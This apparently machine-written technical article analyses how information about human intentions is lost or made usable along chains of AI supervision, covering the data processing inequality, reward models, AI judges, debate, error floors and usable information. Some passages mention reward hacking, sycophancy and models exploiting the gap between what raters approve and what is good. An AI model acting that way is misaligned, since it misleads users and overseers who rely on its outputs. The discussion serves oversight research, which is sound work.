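# Usable and Shannon information in chains of AI supervision

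## Supervision chains and the data processing inequality

A supervision chain is a sequence in which people supervise one AI system, that system supervises the next, and so on. Developers build such chains because a group of human raters can get through thousands of answers, but a large training run can use millions of ratings, so at some point a model has to do the rating. The last system in the chain then learns what people want indirectly, through one or more other models.

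The data processing inequality is a theorem of information theory about this kind of relay. When people pass a message along a chain, no one can know more about the original than the people before them passed on. Applied to AI supervision, the theorem seems to imply that information about human intentions can only be lost as the chain gets longer. This inference is partly correct, but it depends on assumptions that real training pipelines often violate.

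### What a chain looks like

People read a prompt and two candidate answers, then pick the better one. A developer collects many such picks and uses them to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. *AdaJudge* (2026) describes the usual method. The score stands in for human judgment, and the difference between two answers' scores determines the probability that people prefer one to the other. A difference of zero means an even chance, and a large difference means near-certainty. Training adjusts the scores to fit the picks.

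The next model in the chain is an AI judge, a language model that reads a prompt and two answers and writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the dominant training method, in which the judge receives a reward whenever its final verdict matches a label that the developer treats as correct. In a supervision chain, the reward model supplies that label, so the judge earns reward for agreeing with the reward model even when the reward model is wrong about what people prefer. The judge then labels data for a stronger model, the student.

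Call what the chain should convey the target, and write it V. V might be, for each pair of answers, which one people would endorse on reflection. The whole chain is then

V → human ratings → reward model → AI judge → student

Even the first arrow, before any AI is involved, can lose information. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) splits it into two stages, from values to an internal judgment and from that judgment to the feedback a person gives, and shows that the information surviving both stages cannot exceed what the weaker stage transmits. For example, a rater with only two buttons to press cannot fully convey a subtle opinion.

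Real chains are more complicated than the diagram. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), human annotators verified a "gold" set of preferences, and a group of language models then labelled a larger "silver" set, with similar human-labelled pairs in their prompts as examples. The team trained a reward model on the silver labels, used the gold labels to find its mistakes, and ran this loop eight times, accumulating about a million pairs. In the next stage, language models and the best reward model from the first stage sorted through tens of millions more pairs without human annotation. The team trained the final reward models on 26 million curated pairs.

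### The theorem and its proof

Entropy measures uncertainty. If V takes the value v with probability p(v), its entropy is H(V) = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v), in bits. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.469, and a two-headed coin has none. (V counts as random here only in the sense that someone outside does not yet know what people want.)

Conditional entropy, H(V|Y), is the average uncertainty about V that remains once you have seen Y. The difference between the two is the mutual information:

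I(V;Y) = H(V) − H(V|Y)

From here on, "Shannon information" means how much seeing Y reduces uncertainty about V for an observer with unlimited computation. It is zero when Y and V are independent, and it equals H(V) when Y determines V.

Three variables X, Y and Z form a Markov chain, written X → Y → Z, if Z depends on X only through Y. Once you know Y, you can learn nothing more about X from Z. A game of telephone works this way if each player hears only the previous whisper. By the data processing inequality, every Markov chain X → Y → Z satisfies I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

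The proof takes two lines, and Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, give it in this form. The chain rule for mutual information lets you count what Y and Z jointly reveal about X in either order:

I(X;Y,Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z)

The Markov property makes I(X;Z|Y) zero, so I(X;Z) = I(X;Y) − I(X;Y|Z), and since mutual information is never negative, I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

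The last line also gives the exact size of the loss, I(X;Y|Z), which is the information Y still provides about X once Z is known. The loss is zero if a link copies its input or recodes it reversibly, so the theorem rules out gains but does not guarantee a loss. Randomness inside a link does not help. As Li and colleagues point out, sampling more varied outputs from a model adds no information about X unless something correlated with X selects among the samples.

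*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) proves the same result in terms of prediction errors instead of bits, using an imitation argument. Suppose someone predicts the right answer from a summary of a document. Anyone with the full document could write the same summary, apply the same prediction rule, and make the same errors. The best possible predictor with the document therefore does at least as well as the best possible predictor with the summary. In a supervision chain, the human ratings correspond to the document and the judge's labels to the summary. Anyone with the ratings could train the reward model and the judge from them, so under the Markov assumption, the best possible guess about V from the judge's labels can't be better than the best possible guess from the ratings.

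### One bit through noisy links

Suppose V is a fair bit that records whether answer A or answer B is better. It passes through a chain of links, each of which flips it 10% of the time, independently of everything else. After one link, the information left is 1 bit minus the entropy of a 10/90 coin, which is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

After two links, the bit is wrong if exactly one of them flipped it, since two flips cancel. That happens with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and 0.320 bits of information remain. After three links, the error probability is 0.244 and 0.198 bits remain.

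| Links | Chance the bit is wrong | Information left (bits) | Upper bound, 0.64ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.531 | 0.640 |
| 2 | 18% | 0.320 | 0.410 |
| 3 | 24.4% | 0.198 | 0.262 |
| 10 | 44.6% | 0.008 | 0.012 |

Information is lost much faster than accuracy. One link still gets the answer right 90% of the time, but almost half the information is lost because the receiver does not know which 10% of the answers are wrong.

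The last column comes from strong data processing inequalities. The ordinary inequality guarantees only that a link does not increase information, while the strong versions give a minimum loss. Polyanskiy and Wu (2015) survey these results in *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* and define a link's contraction factor as the largest share of incoming information that the link can pass on. Formally, this is the largest value of I(U;Y)/I(U;X) over every upstream variable U that reaches the output Y only through the input X. For a link that flips a bit with probability p, the factor is (1−2p)², a result from Rudolf Ahlswede and Péter Gács in 1976. With p = 0.1, the factor is 0.8² = 0.64, so each link passes on at most 64% of the information that reaches it, and n links pass on at most 0.64ⁿ of the original information.

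The factor is squared because, when the signal is weak, information is proportional to the square of the correlation between a link's output and V. If the two answers are coded as +1 and −1, a link with flip probability p multiplies that correlation by 1−2p, here 0.8, so each link keeps 0.8², or 64%, of the information in a weak signal. A strong signal loses a larger share. The first link keeps 53% of the information, the second keeps 60% of the remainder, the third 62%, and the ratio rises towards 64% as the signal weakens.

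A bound proved in *A Sharp Mutual Information Bound for Binary Pairs* (Guo, 2026) also explains exactly the gap between 0.64 and 0.531 at the first link. It is the tightest possible upper limit on the information shared by two binary variables with a given contraction factor, and for a factor of 0.64 it is 0.531 bits. Apart from independent variables, only a fair bit sent through symmetric flips reaches the limit. The example is therefore the best case among binary links with that factor, and a lopsided one would keep less.

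An error rate of ten percent is probably too low for a real link. One of the 8-billion-parameter reward models that Liu and colleagues trained scored 70.6% on a benchmark of real human preferences. If its misses were random flips, the contraction factor would be about 0.17, a single link would carry about 0.13 bits per comparison, and two such links in a row would carry about 0.02 bits. I would not take those figures too literally as a measure of the model's noise, because human raters disagree, and even a perfect model of the average rater would miss some individual votes.

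There are two further reasons not to read the table as a forecast. First, a chain carries many overlapping comparisons, and a thousand noisy ratings that all reflect one principle can identify that principle far better than any single rating can. The theorem still holds for the dataset as a whole, but the per-bit decay does not carry over to the principle. Second, the loss depends on the kind of noise in each link. Polyanskiy and Wu report that a link with finitely many inputs and outputs has a contraction factor below 1 whenever it cannot transmit anything without error. If a link never confuses two particular inputs, the distinction between them can survive any number of such links. A chain might therefore go on separating bomb-making instructions from bread recipes indefinitely while losing information about which of two decent essays people would have preferred.

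### The information-loss argument

With these pieces in place, the argument that AI supervision must lose touch with human intentions is short. The chain from V to the student is a Markov chain. Each link is noisy, so each has a contraction factor below 1. If the factors stay below some fixed number less than 1, the information that reaches the end shrinks towards zero as links are added, and a student with almost no information about V cannot reliably act on it. Three assumptions hold this up:

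1. The target enters the chain only through human judgment, and only at the start.
2. Each link sees nothing except the output of the link before it.
3. Shannon information is the quantity that decides how well the last system performs.

The assumptions about where the target enters and what each link sees together make the sequence a Markov chain. Without them, the theorem still holds but bounds a different quantity. Li and colleagues show that when a link receives an outside signal W along with its usual input Y, its output can carry up to I(V;Y) + I(V;W|Y) of information about V. The bound rises by the information W adds about V beyond what Y provides, which is zero if W only repeats Y.

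The Skywork pipeline is not a pure chain. Its language-model annotators had direct access to human-labelled examples, not just the reward model's output, and new human labels entered as the first stage was repeated. The annotators had also been trained on a great deal of human writing. These routes may not have brought in much information about V, but because of them, the pipeline's information loss can't be calculated by multiplying contraction factors along a single chain.

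The assumption about Shannon information is different because it concerns what the bits can be used for. Mutual information limits the best guess an ideal observer could make, but a real model is a finite program and may perform well below that limit. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, are otherwise sceptical about self-improving AI, but they concede that the inequality sets an upper limit and that, under finite resources, different representations and search procedures can make different parts of the same information accessible. A student can therefore improve while the information available to it stays flat or even falls, provided it started far enough below its limit.

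### Where the worry comes up

The argument has no standard statement. Researchers in several fields have arrived at parts of it, usually while trying to explain something else, and they do not all mean the same thing by lost information.

In AI feedback, a model learns from a model's preference judgments instead of a person's, and it is puzzling that this works. *Why Does RLAIF Work At All?* (Young, 2026) considers a model that judges its own outputs against a written list of principles and then trains on those judgments. This seems to add no new information, and Young notes the apparent tension with the data processing inequality. It is unclear why the model would write harmful answers if it could identify them, or what its judgments are worth if it could not.

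A similar problem arises in research on self-training. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) observes that a model's gains from critiquing its own work seem at first to contradict a theorem that self-training cannot create information the model lacked. The paper then discusses the "hidden knowledge" hypothesis, which holds that the model already had the information but it was hard to extract. Under this hypothesis, the theorem is true but does not rule out the gains.

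The inequality has been used most explicitly in the literature on debate, in which several models argue over an answer, sometimes in front of a judge. *The Reasoning Trap* (Shin, 2026) treats successive rounds as a Markov chain that starts from the evidence, so each round can carry no more information about the evidence than the round before, unless the evidence is reintroduced. Shin concludes that proposals to supervise strong AI through debate need a continuing supply of outside evidence. In one debate setup, Shin found that accuracy stayed at 88% of its starting level while a score for how well the evidence supported the models' claims fell by 43%. However, the score counts supported claims and does not measure mutual information. The theorem also requires each round to depend only on the previous one, which does not hold if a debater can still read the evidence.

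Others have used the inequality more narrowly. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, show that debate aimed at consensus can discard disagreements that would have changed an ideal judge's mind. Tran and Kiela compared single models with teams of models, given equal budgets of thinking tokens, on questions that take several reasoning steps. The single model was best or statistically tied for best at every budget except the smallest. Their analysis also allows that a team passing well-organised messages can outperform a single model that makes poor use of a long context, even though the messages contain no more information than the context.

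*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) is the most careful of these papers about scope. If every agent has the same evidence, no conversation among them can add information about the answer. But this result applies to an ideal reader of the transcript, and a bounded model can still gain from the extra computation in a conversation. The theorem therefore cannot show whether debate beats sampling one model many times, which has to be tested by experiment.

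*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) orders training methods by their distance from human supervision, with case-by-case human ratings at one end, and associates each step away from people with a different source of error. For instance, if a model is rewarded for agreement among its own answers, training can reinforce the mistakes those answers share. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes how errors compound in training and among cooperating AI agents, and recommends reintroducing information tied to the intended goal at certain points. This is more a remedy for the problem than a rebuttal of the argument, since the paper accepts that a chain without such points will drift.

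The rebuttals differ in which assumption they give up:

- People who stress computation reject the idea that Shannon information decides performance, because a link can turn information that a limited model could not exploit into usable information, which it can.
- Those who point to pretraining deny that the target enters only through human judgment at the start, since a model that has read a large body of human text already has a side channel to what people value.
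- Work on weak-to-strong generalization, in which a stronger model trained on a weaker model's labels outperforms the weaker model, denies that each link sees only the previous link's output, because the student also sees the task itself and brings its own knowledge to it.

That last effect already repeats from link to link in some chains. In *Trust Functions* (2026), the first teacher is a model with 0.6 billion parameters, each student becomes the next student's teacher, and a filter selects which of the teacher's labels to trust. On strategy games, performance rose along the chain, and the final 14-billion-parameter student beat a model of the same size trained on the correct answers with a matched budget.

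## Error floors when human judgment is the only source

The information-loss argument ends with a student that has too few bits about the target, but it doesn't establish how many mistakes the student must make or whether more data would prevent them. *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck* (Rodriguez Dominguez, 2026) tries to answer both questions. It argues that a model which learns about its target only from people has a minimum error above zero, which no increase in model size, data or compute can remove. Rodriguez Dominguez calls this the Human-Bounded Intelligence limit.

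### From a limit on bits to a minimum error

The chain has three members:

V → S → Θ

V denotes the target, S the human signal (such as a label or a ranking), and Θ the trained model's parameters. If Θ depends on V only through S, the data processing inequality gives I(V;Θ) ≤ I(V;S). We write C for I(V;S).

Rodriguez Dominguez uses rate–distortion theory, which Claude Shannon developed for lossy compression, to convert a limit on bits into a minimum error. Distortion, D, is the average error in a reconstruction, such as the blur in a compressed photograph. The rate R(D) is the smallest number of bits per symbol that allows a reconstruction with average error D. Rougher reconstructions need fewer bits, so R(D) falls as D rises. A model with average error D must hold at least R(D) bits about the target, and it can't hold more than C. So R(D) ≤ C, and inverting R gives the minimum error, D ≥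 R⁻¹(C).

For a fair bit, with error measured as the share of wrong guesses, R(D) = 1 − h(D), where h(D) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability D. A rater who flips the bit 10% of the time passes on 0.531 bits of information. Solving 1 − h(D) = 0.531 gives D = 10%, so no learner of any size can guess the bit from that label with an error rate below 10%.

That holds for one label, but combining labels can reduce the error. If three raters each independently flip the bit 10% of the time, their majority is wrong 2.8% of the time, and with five raters it is wrong 0.9% of the time. Rodriguez Dominguez's inequality compares the information in a single signal with parameters trained on n signals. When all n signals bear on the same target, the limit should be the information in the whole training set, which can grow with n. A floor remains only if that total is less than the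 target requires, which depends on the kind of error people make.

### Which errors more labels can remove

Rodriguez Dominguez names three sources of loss. Annotation noise is random error that averages to zero, such as a misclick. Preference distortion is recurring bias, such as a preference for long or confident answers. Semantic compression happens when different targets produce the same signal, as with the rater who has only two buttons. In the paper, the floor is a sum of three terms, one for each source.

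The noise term should not be part of the error floor, at least with infinite data. Under squared error, zero-mean noise adds the same amount to every predictor's loss, so the best predictor stays the best. Randomly flipped preference labels behave much the same way. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) analyses a training method that corrects for such flips, and proves that its shortfall from the best policy shrinks like √(d/n)/(1−2ε), where n is the number of labels, d the number of parameters and ε the flip rate. At a 40% flip rate, the shortfall is five times as large as with clean labels, and making up the difference takes 25 times as much data, but the shortfall still goes to zero as n grows.

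Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, found no floor from noise in practice either. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the annotator and trained much smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. Even when 33.6% of the labels disagreed with the annotator's scores, the best gain the small models could deliver kept growing roughly as √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. This growth is slow, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by only about 40%.

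Preference distortion is much more serious, because additional labels repeat the same mistake. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that reward models learn what people approve of, and that a model can exploit the difference between what people approve of and what is good. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) works out when this kind of error can be corrected. It models the log odds that a rater picks one answer over another as η + βΔ, where Δ is the difference in value the rater would see after careful thought, β is how much attention they pay, and η is a default tendency, such as a liking for a familiar format. If attention is weak but not zero, identifying the better answer takes on the order of 1/(β²Δ²) labels, so halving attention quadruples the number needed. If attention is zero, no number of labels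 is enough. And if the defaults are unknown and unrestricted, any set of choice frequencies is compatible with any ranking of the answers.

Uneven attention can lead a reward model to rank answers wrongly even when most raters judge each comparison correctly. Xing gives an example with answers A, B and C, worth 2, 1 and 0. Raters easily see that B beats C but barely notice that A beats either of them. A reward model has to give each answer a single score, and the scores that best fit the labels put B above A, however many labels there are. The labels contain enough information to rank the answers correctly, since the three majority votes give the right order, but the reward model loses it.

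It is less clear how much this matters in real data. Xing tested votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare language models, and rejected the hypothesis that a single score per model could explain them. But the misfit was only 0.0034 bits per comparison, and pooling votes across different people and prompts could also have caused it.

Semantic compression sets a floor on error when the distinction it loses matters. A comparison records which answer someone prefers but almost nothing about how strongly. Xing measured this in an experiment where 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. Each choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer and 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. Response times carried 0.035 bits about the size, so recording them would recover some of the information that the choice leaves out.

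When comparisons come from a group, the lost information can change which decision is right. Six people who mildly prefer A and four who badly need B produce the same 60/40 split as ten people who hardly care. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that populations with different welfare can produce identical comparison data, and that collecting more of the same data cannot distinguish them. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) finds that the best worst-case guarantee any method can offer is that the ideal policy's average welfare is at most about β/2 times that of the method's policy. Here β measures how sharply people's choices respond to differences in value.

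### What the main theorem assumes

The rate–distortion argument is one of several in the paper. The main theorem relates the human-signal loss, which training minimises and which measures disagreement with the human signal, to the true loss, which measures error about the target. Under the theorem's assumptions, training reaches the minimum of the human-signal loss, and every predictor at that minimum has a true loss at least γ > 0 above the best possible. The trained model's true loss is therefore at least γ above the best possible.

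The proof is valid, but the error floor is one of its premises, so it gives no reason to believe that human ratings point to the wrong optimum. The theorem also covers only learners that minimise this particular loss. If a developer knows that raters overvalue length and corrects for it, the theorem no longer applies.

Rodriguez Dominguez then derives the floor again in six mathematical frameworks, but some of these derivations add no independent support. Two of them, from operator theory and from PAC-Bayes theory (which bounds a model's error on new data), assume the gap again in different notation. The version for reinforcement learning from human feedback is false as stated. In that version, any bias that varies between policies makes the policy that people reward worse than the truly best one. But if one answer is worth 1 and another 0, and raters add a bonus of 0.5 to the first, the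 bias varies, but the answer with the highest reward is still the best one.

The causal version is probably the strongest form of the information-loss argument, because it holds even with unlimited data and for every learning method. Suppose that for some inputs, two different targets produce exactly the same distribution of human signals. Raters who cannot read code, for example, might approve a sound program and one with a hidden flaw at the same rate. No number of signals can then distinguish the two targets, and a learner with no other information will be wrong on those inputs at least as often as the less likely target is the true one.

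### Ratings alone or the whole human record

Rodriguez Dominguez makes the demanding assumption that all information about the target available in training comes through the human channel, and counts curated text as part of that channel, along with labels, rankings and demonstrations.

Researchers draw this line in different places. *Position* (2026), which is about image models, holds that human supervision also enters "unsupervised" training through the choice of data and learning objectives. The ladder in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* instead classifies methods by whether continued learning needs people, regardless of who made the original data.

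The floor depends heavily on what the channel includes. If it includes only ratings, C may be small, but the assumption of a single source fails for any language model trained on human writing, since a second source raises the limit by whatever information it adds. For example, raters may miss a flaw in a program that a textbook describes in detail. The assumption is much more plausible if the channel includes everything people have written, but C is then enormous and nobody has measured it. There could still be a floor under the whole human record, particularly for questions people have never considered, but a low score from a model trained on a few thousand ratings is not evidence of where that floor lies.

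For some targets, people are not the only possible source of information. Rodriguez Dominguez proves that an auxiliary signal, such as the result of running a program, lowers the information-theoretic floor if it adds information about the target, and removes the floor if it settles the target completely. Running code can settle whether it passes its tests, but there is no program to run that would settle which of two outcomes people would endorse.

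### The experiments

The experiments on real preferences used Anthropic's public dataset of human comparisons between chatbot answers, with 1,000 pairs for training and 300 for testing. Rodriguez Dominguez trained three small reward models on the human labels. The "hybrid" versions combined each reward model's score with a score based on the probability that TinyLlama, a small language model, assigned to each answer. Another experiment varied the amount of training data.

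| Model | Human-only, 1,000 pairs | Best hybrid, 1,000 pairs | Human-only, 2,000 pairs | Human-only, 16,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 0.399 | 0.458 | 0.373 | 0.437 |
| DistilRoBERTa | 0.433 | 0.440 | 0.355 | 0.441 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.441 | 0.465 | 0.349 | 0.457 |

The figures in the table are shares of test pairs ranked correctly, and all of them are below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. With 300 pairs, the standard error for random guessing is about 2.9 percentage points, so 0.399 is too low to be bad luck, and reversing all of that model's verdicts would give about 60%. Something seems to have gone wrong, perhaps swapped labels or a surface feature whose correlation with the correct ranking was reversed in the test set.

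The task is learnable. *Elephant in the Room* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2024) tested ten reward models on a cleaned version of the same dataset. Nine scored above 50% on the mixed test set, and the best scored 80%. Reward models from OpenAssistant, built on encoders broadly like the ones in the table, score between 59% and 72% on two other sets of human comparisons.

Below-chance scores also undermine the comparison with the hybrids, because mixing pure noise into such a model will raise its score towards 50%. The hybrid gains therefore don't show that TinyLlama contributed any information. TinyLlama is also a strange choice of outside source, because it learned from human text, which the paper counts as human supervision. Flipping 40% of the training labels lowered BERT-tiny's score only from 0.399 to 0.389, which suggests that it had learned little from the labels.

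The results also do not show a floor, since human-only accuracy mostly kept rising up to 16,000 pairs. Hybrids did worse than human-only training in 4 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset size, although Rodriguez Dominguez reports that they matched or beat it at every scale.

The other tests add little evidence. In a synthetic task with a known reward, a measure of distortion rose from 0.632 to 4.965 as the weight on the human signal went from zero to one, yet accuracy stayed between 49% and 51%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the human-only scorer picked the correct solution 69.6% of the time. Accuracy reached 100% as weight shifted to the auxiliary signal, but that signal was whether the solution's answer was correct. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, adding the test results to the human score left the result at 0.481, which Rodriguez Dominguez attributes to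 how the two scores were normalised.

### The Alignment Bottleneck

Cao's *The Alignment Bottleneck*, which divides human feedback into judgment and expression, has no experiments, but its floor has a cleaner derivation. Cao imagines M possible targets, chosen so that the right action for one is wrong for all the others. Fano's inequality, a standard result about guessing with limited information, then gives a minimum error rate. In bits, and counting every wrong action as a full error, it is

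error ≥ 1 − (C + 1)/log₂ M

where C is now the capacity of the narrower of the two stages. Suppose a person wants one of 1,024 things, which takes 10 bits to specify, and their feedback carries 3 bits. The error rate is then at least 60%, and getting it down to 10% would need at least 8 bits of feedback. For a plain choice between two answers the formula gives zero or less, so it sets no floor at all.

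Cao emphasises that the number of training labels does not appear in the bound. That is correct, but each piece of feedback in this model concerns a freshly drawn target, so earlier feedback cannot reveal the current one. If several messages concerned the same target, their information could add up, and three independent messages of 3 bits each would be enough to bring the bound to zero.

The same capacity enters Cao's upper bound, which comes from PAC-Bayes theory. Under this bound, the true error is at most the training error plus a penalty for how far training has moved the model from its starting point. Cao shows that capacity limits the expected size of this movement, but the limit grows in proportion to the number of labels. The penalty divides the movement by that number, which leaves a term of about √(C/2), with the capacity C in nats, that more data cannot shrink. At 3 bits this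 term is above 1, so the capacity limit alone gives no useful bound on an error rate, which cannot exceed 1. More capacity lowers the error floor but loosens the upper bound. The floor and the upper bound apply to the same error only if the training data come from the same artificial mixture of M targets and the training loss matches the true loss.

Cao splits what a model learns from its training data into information about the targets and everything else, such as noise and the raters' habits. Capacity limits the first part, so Cao predicts that a strong optimiser will fit the rest if it keeps reducing its training loss after reaching that limit. Cao suggests that this causes sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking. The split alone can't establish that, because "everything else" includes memorised misclicks, which may do no harm, as well as a rater's weakness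 for flattery, which a model can exploit with every user.

Aouad and colleagues offer some support for the general pattern. In their theory, the achievable gain grows as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where K measures how far optimisation has moved the policy from its starting point. Pushing K well past log M brings no further benefit and risks optimising for the reward model's errors. But their limit rises with the number of comparisons, because all the comparisons inform a single reward function.

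## How computation makes existing information usable

The error floors above apply to an observer with unlimited computation. A real student's error can be far above its floor just because the student can't work out what its training signal implies. A link in the chain that does some of that work in advance can help the student without adding any information about the target.

### Usable information

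Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace the ideal observer with one who can only use predictors from a fixed set, called a predictive family. Each predictor f takes either a signal x or an empty input ∅ and returns a probability distribution over whatever it has to predict. The family might be all linear models, or all neural networks of a certain size. The only condition, called optional ignorance, is that if a predictor in the family can return a distribution P, the family must also contain a predictor that returns P for every input. The observer can therefore ignore the signal, so receiving one never makes the best available prediction worse.

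Xu and colleagues write V for the family, but V already stands for the target here, so we write F. The restricted entropy of the target is the lowest average log loss that the family can reach, without the signal or with it:

H_F(V) = min over f in F of E[−log f\[∅\](V)]

H_F(V|X) = min over f in F of E[−log f\[X\](V)]

(If no single predictor attains the minimum, the value is the limit that the family can approach.) Usable information is the difference between the two:

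I_F(X→V) = H_F(V) − H_F(V|X)

If F, the family of functions allowed for prediction, contains every possible function, usable information is the same as Shannon information. With a smaller family, usable information depends on direction, since Y can be easy to predict from X while X is nearly impossible to predict from Y. Cryptography relies on functions like this, which are easy to compute and very hard to invert.

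The paper's main example is RSA, an encryption scheme with a public encryption key. The ciphertext and the public key together determine the message, so the ciphertext has as much Shannon information about, say, the message's topic as the message does. But a program built to read ordinary text gets almost nothing from the ciphertext and a great deal from the message. Decryption therefore raises usable information, although the data processing inequality rules out any rise in Shannon information.

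The difference also appears in less contrived data. Xu and colleagues used videos in which digits moved deterministically across 20 frames, so every pair of frames shared the same amount of Shannon information. But an image model could predict a frame better from a nearby frame than from a distant one, and the researchers used this to recover the order of frames less than nine steps apart.

To estimate usable information in practice, you train one model with the input and another with a blank in its place, then compare their log losses on held-out data. In *Data Checklist*, Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) did this for SNLI, a dataset in which the task is to tell whether one sentence follows from another. They found 0.969 bits of usable information per example, and 0.289 bits in just the words the two sentences share, which should be nearly irrelevant. They also tested datasets of human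 preferences between chatbot answers and found that the difference in length often predicted which answer people preferred. A preference dataset can therefore contain plenty of usable information about which answer raters picked, but much of it may concern length rather than what they would endorse on reflection.

### Hidden and lost information

Suppose the target is the parity of 21 independent fair bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are ones and 0 otherwise. The bits determine the parity, so they carry exactly 1 bit of Shannon information about it.

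Now suppose the observer can only use logistic predictors, which add up the bits with adjustable weights, add a constant, and convert the total z into a probability. Code the parity as s = +1 for odd and −1 for even. The log loss of a logistic predictor, in natural units, is then

log(2 cosh(z/2)) − sz/2

The second term averages to zero. Whatever value any one bit takes, the other 20 make odd and even equally likely, so s is uncorrelated with each bit and with any weighted sum of them. The first term is smallest at z = 0, where it equals log 2, or 1 bit. The best logistic predictor therefore gives every input a probability of 50%. It could do this without the bits, so the usable information is zero.

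If an earlier link in the chain computes the parity of the 21 bits and passes it on, a logistic predictor can use the result directly, and usable information rises to 1 bit. Shannon information was already 1 bit. But if something erases one of the 21 bits before anyone computes the parity, the remaining 20 are independent of the parity of all 21. Both kinds of information are then zero, and no later computation can increase either.

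| What the student receives | Shannon information (bits) | Usable by a logistic predictor (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| All 21 bits | 1 | 0 |
| The parity of all 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Any 20 of the bits | 0 | 0 |
| The parity of any 20 | 0 | 0 |

Information is hidden from a model if the signal contains it but the model cannot extract it, and lost if the signal no longer contains it. A later link with more computing power can recover hidden information, but lost information has to come in again from outside.

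When a student guesses at random, the signal may have lost the information the student needs, or the student may be unable to use information that is still there. Its score is the same in both cases. If a more capable predictor does better on the same signal, the signal contained some information that the student couldn't use. Otherwise, the information may be gone, or the new predictor may also be too weak.

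Hidden information can be mistaken for lost information in real systems. Some methods for fair machine learning try to remove a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, from a dataset's features, and test the result by training a neural network to predict the attribute. On three standard datasets, Xu and colleagues found that even when the kind of network used in training could not predict the attribute from the features, other kinds could. Similarly, *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a highly nonlinear encoding inside a network can hold a lot of Shannon information about a property but little that a restricted reader can use.

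The order of computation and noise matters too. If a link computes the parity and noise then flips the result 10% of the time, 0.531 bits survive. If the same noise affects each of the 21 raw bits before a link computes the parity, the parity comes out wrong 49.5% of the time and about 0.00006 bits survive. Information that depends on many details at once is easy to lose before it has been computed. In a supervision chain, this is a reason to do the difficult interpretation early, close to the original human judgments, rather than leave it to a later model that receives only noisy copies.

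### When Shannon information is still a ceiling

Usable information can rise along a chain, but in most cases it can't exceed the Shannon information. This limit holds if the family can express the target's true overall distribution, meaning how often each value occurs across all cases.

*Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training* (2020) gives a short proof that usable information cannot exceed Shannon information when the label frequencies are known. Any predictor's average log loss equals the true conditional entropy plus a divergence that is never negative, so H_F(V|X) ≥ H(V|X). If the predictor family F can express the overall label distribution, then H_F(V) = H(V). Subtracting the inequality from this equality gives I_F(X→V) ≤ I(X;V).

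With two possible answers, the condition is easy to meet, because the family only has to be able to output the base rate, such as 50%, and almost any classifier with an adjustable constant can do that. In a true Markov chain, a student may therefore get more information from an AI judge's labels than from the raw human ratings, but not more than an ideal observer could get from those ratings.

If the condition fails, usable information can far exceed Shannon information. Suppose the target is a number with variance 100, and the family consists of bell curves with a fixed variance of ½ and a centre that is a linear function of the signal. Log loss is then the squared error plus a constant. Xu and colleagues show that usable information in this family equals R² times the target's variance, where R² is the share of that variance explained by the best linear fit. With R² = 0.5, the signal cuts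 the average squared error from 100 to 50, so the usable information is 50 nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). If the signal and target are jointly normal, the Shannon information is −½ ln(1 − 0.5), or about 0.35 nats.

Every predictor in the family is overconfident, since it assumes a standard deviation of 0.7 for a target whose standard deviation is 10. The signal mostly reduces the penalty for this overconfidence, so the extra 49.65 nats are not knowledge about the target. If the predictors can also adjust their variance, usable information drops to 0.35 nats. A measured gain in usable information is therefore hard to interpret unless the no-signal predictor was sensible.

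Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, prove a version of the ceiling for an agent that must learn to read the signal from limited data. The agent starts with prior beliefs, updates them on some examples, and then makes predictions. Their measure, Bayesian mutual information, is the amount by which seeing the signal reduces the agent's average log loss. It cannot exceed Shannon information if the agent's guess without the signal is at least as close to the true overall distribution as the average of its guesses with the signal. The fixed-variance family does not meet this condition, because an average of many narrow curves with different centres is wider, and closer to the truth, than any one of them.

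A signal can also make such an agent's predictions worse. Suppose two fair coins are independent, but the agent believes they match with probability 2/3. Seeing the first coin then raises its average log loss on the second by 0.085 bits. With enough data, the measure converges to usable information under some technical conditions, and to Shannon information if the agent's beliefs allow for the true distribution. A student that has seen few examples may gain less from a signal than its architecture would allow, or even predict worse with it.

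Zenil and colleagues put the ceiling into the definition itself. In their example, a single 1 sits at a random position in a row of n zeros, and a learner can inspect only b positions. The learner's information about the location is

log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) log₂(n − b)

A full row of 1,024 positions contains 10 bits of information about the location. A learner that inspects 512 of them gets 5.5 bits on average. Inspecting more positions raises that average, even though the row doesn't change.

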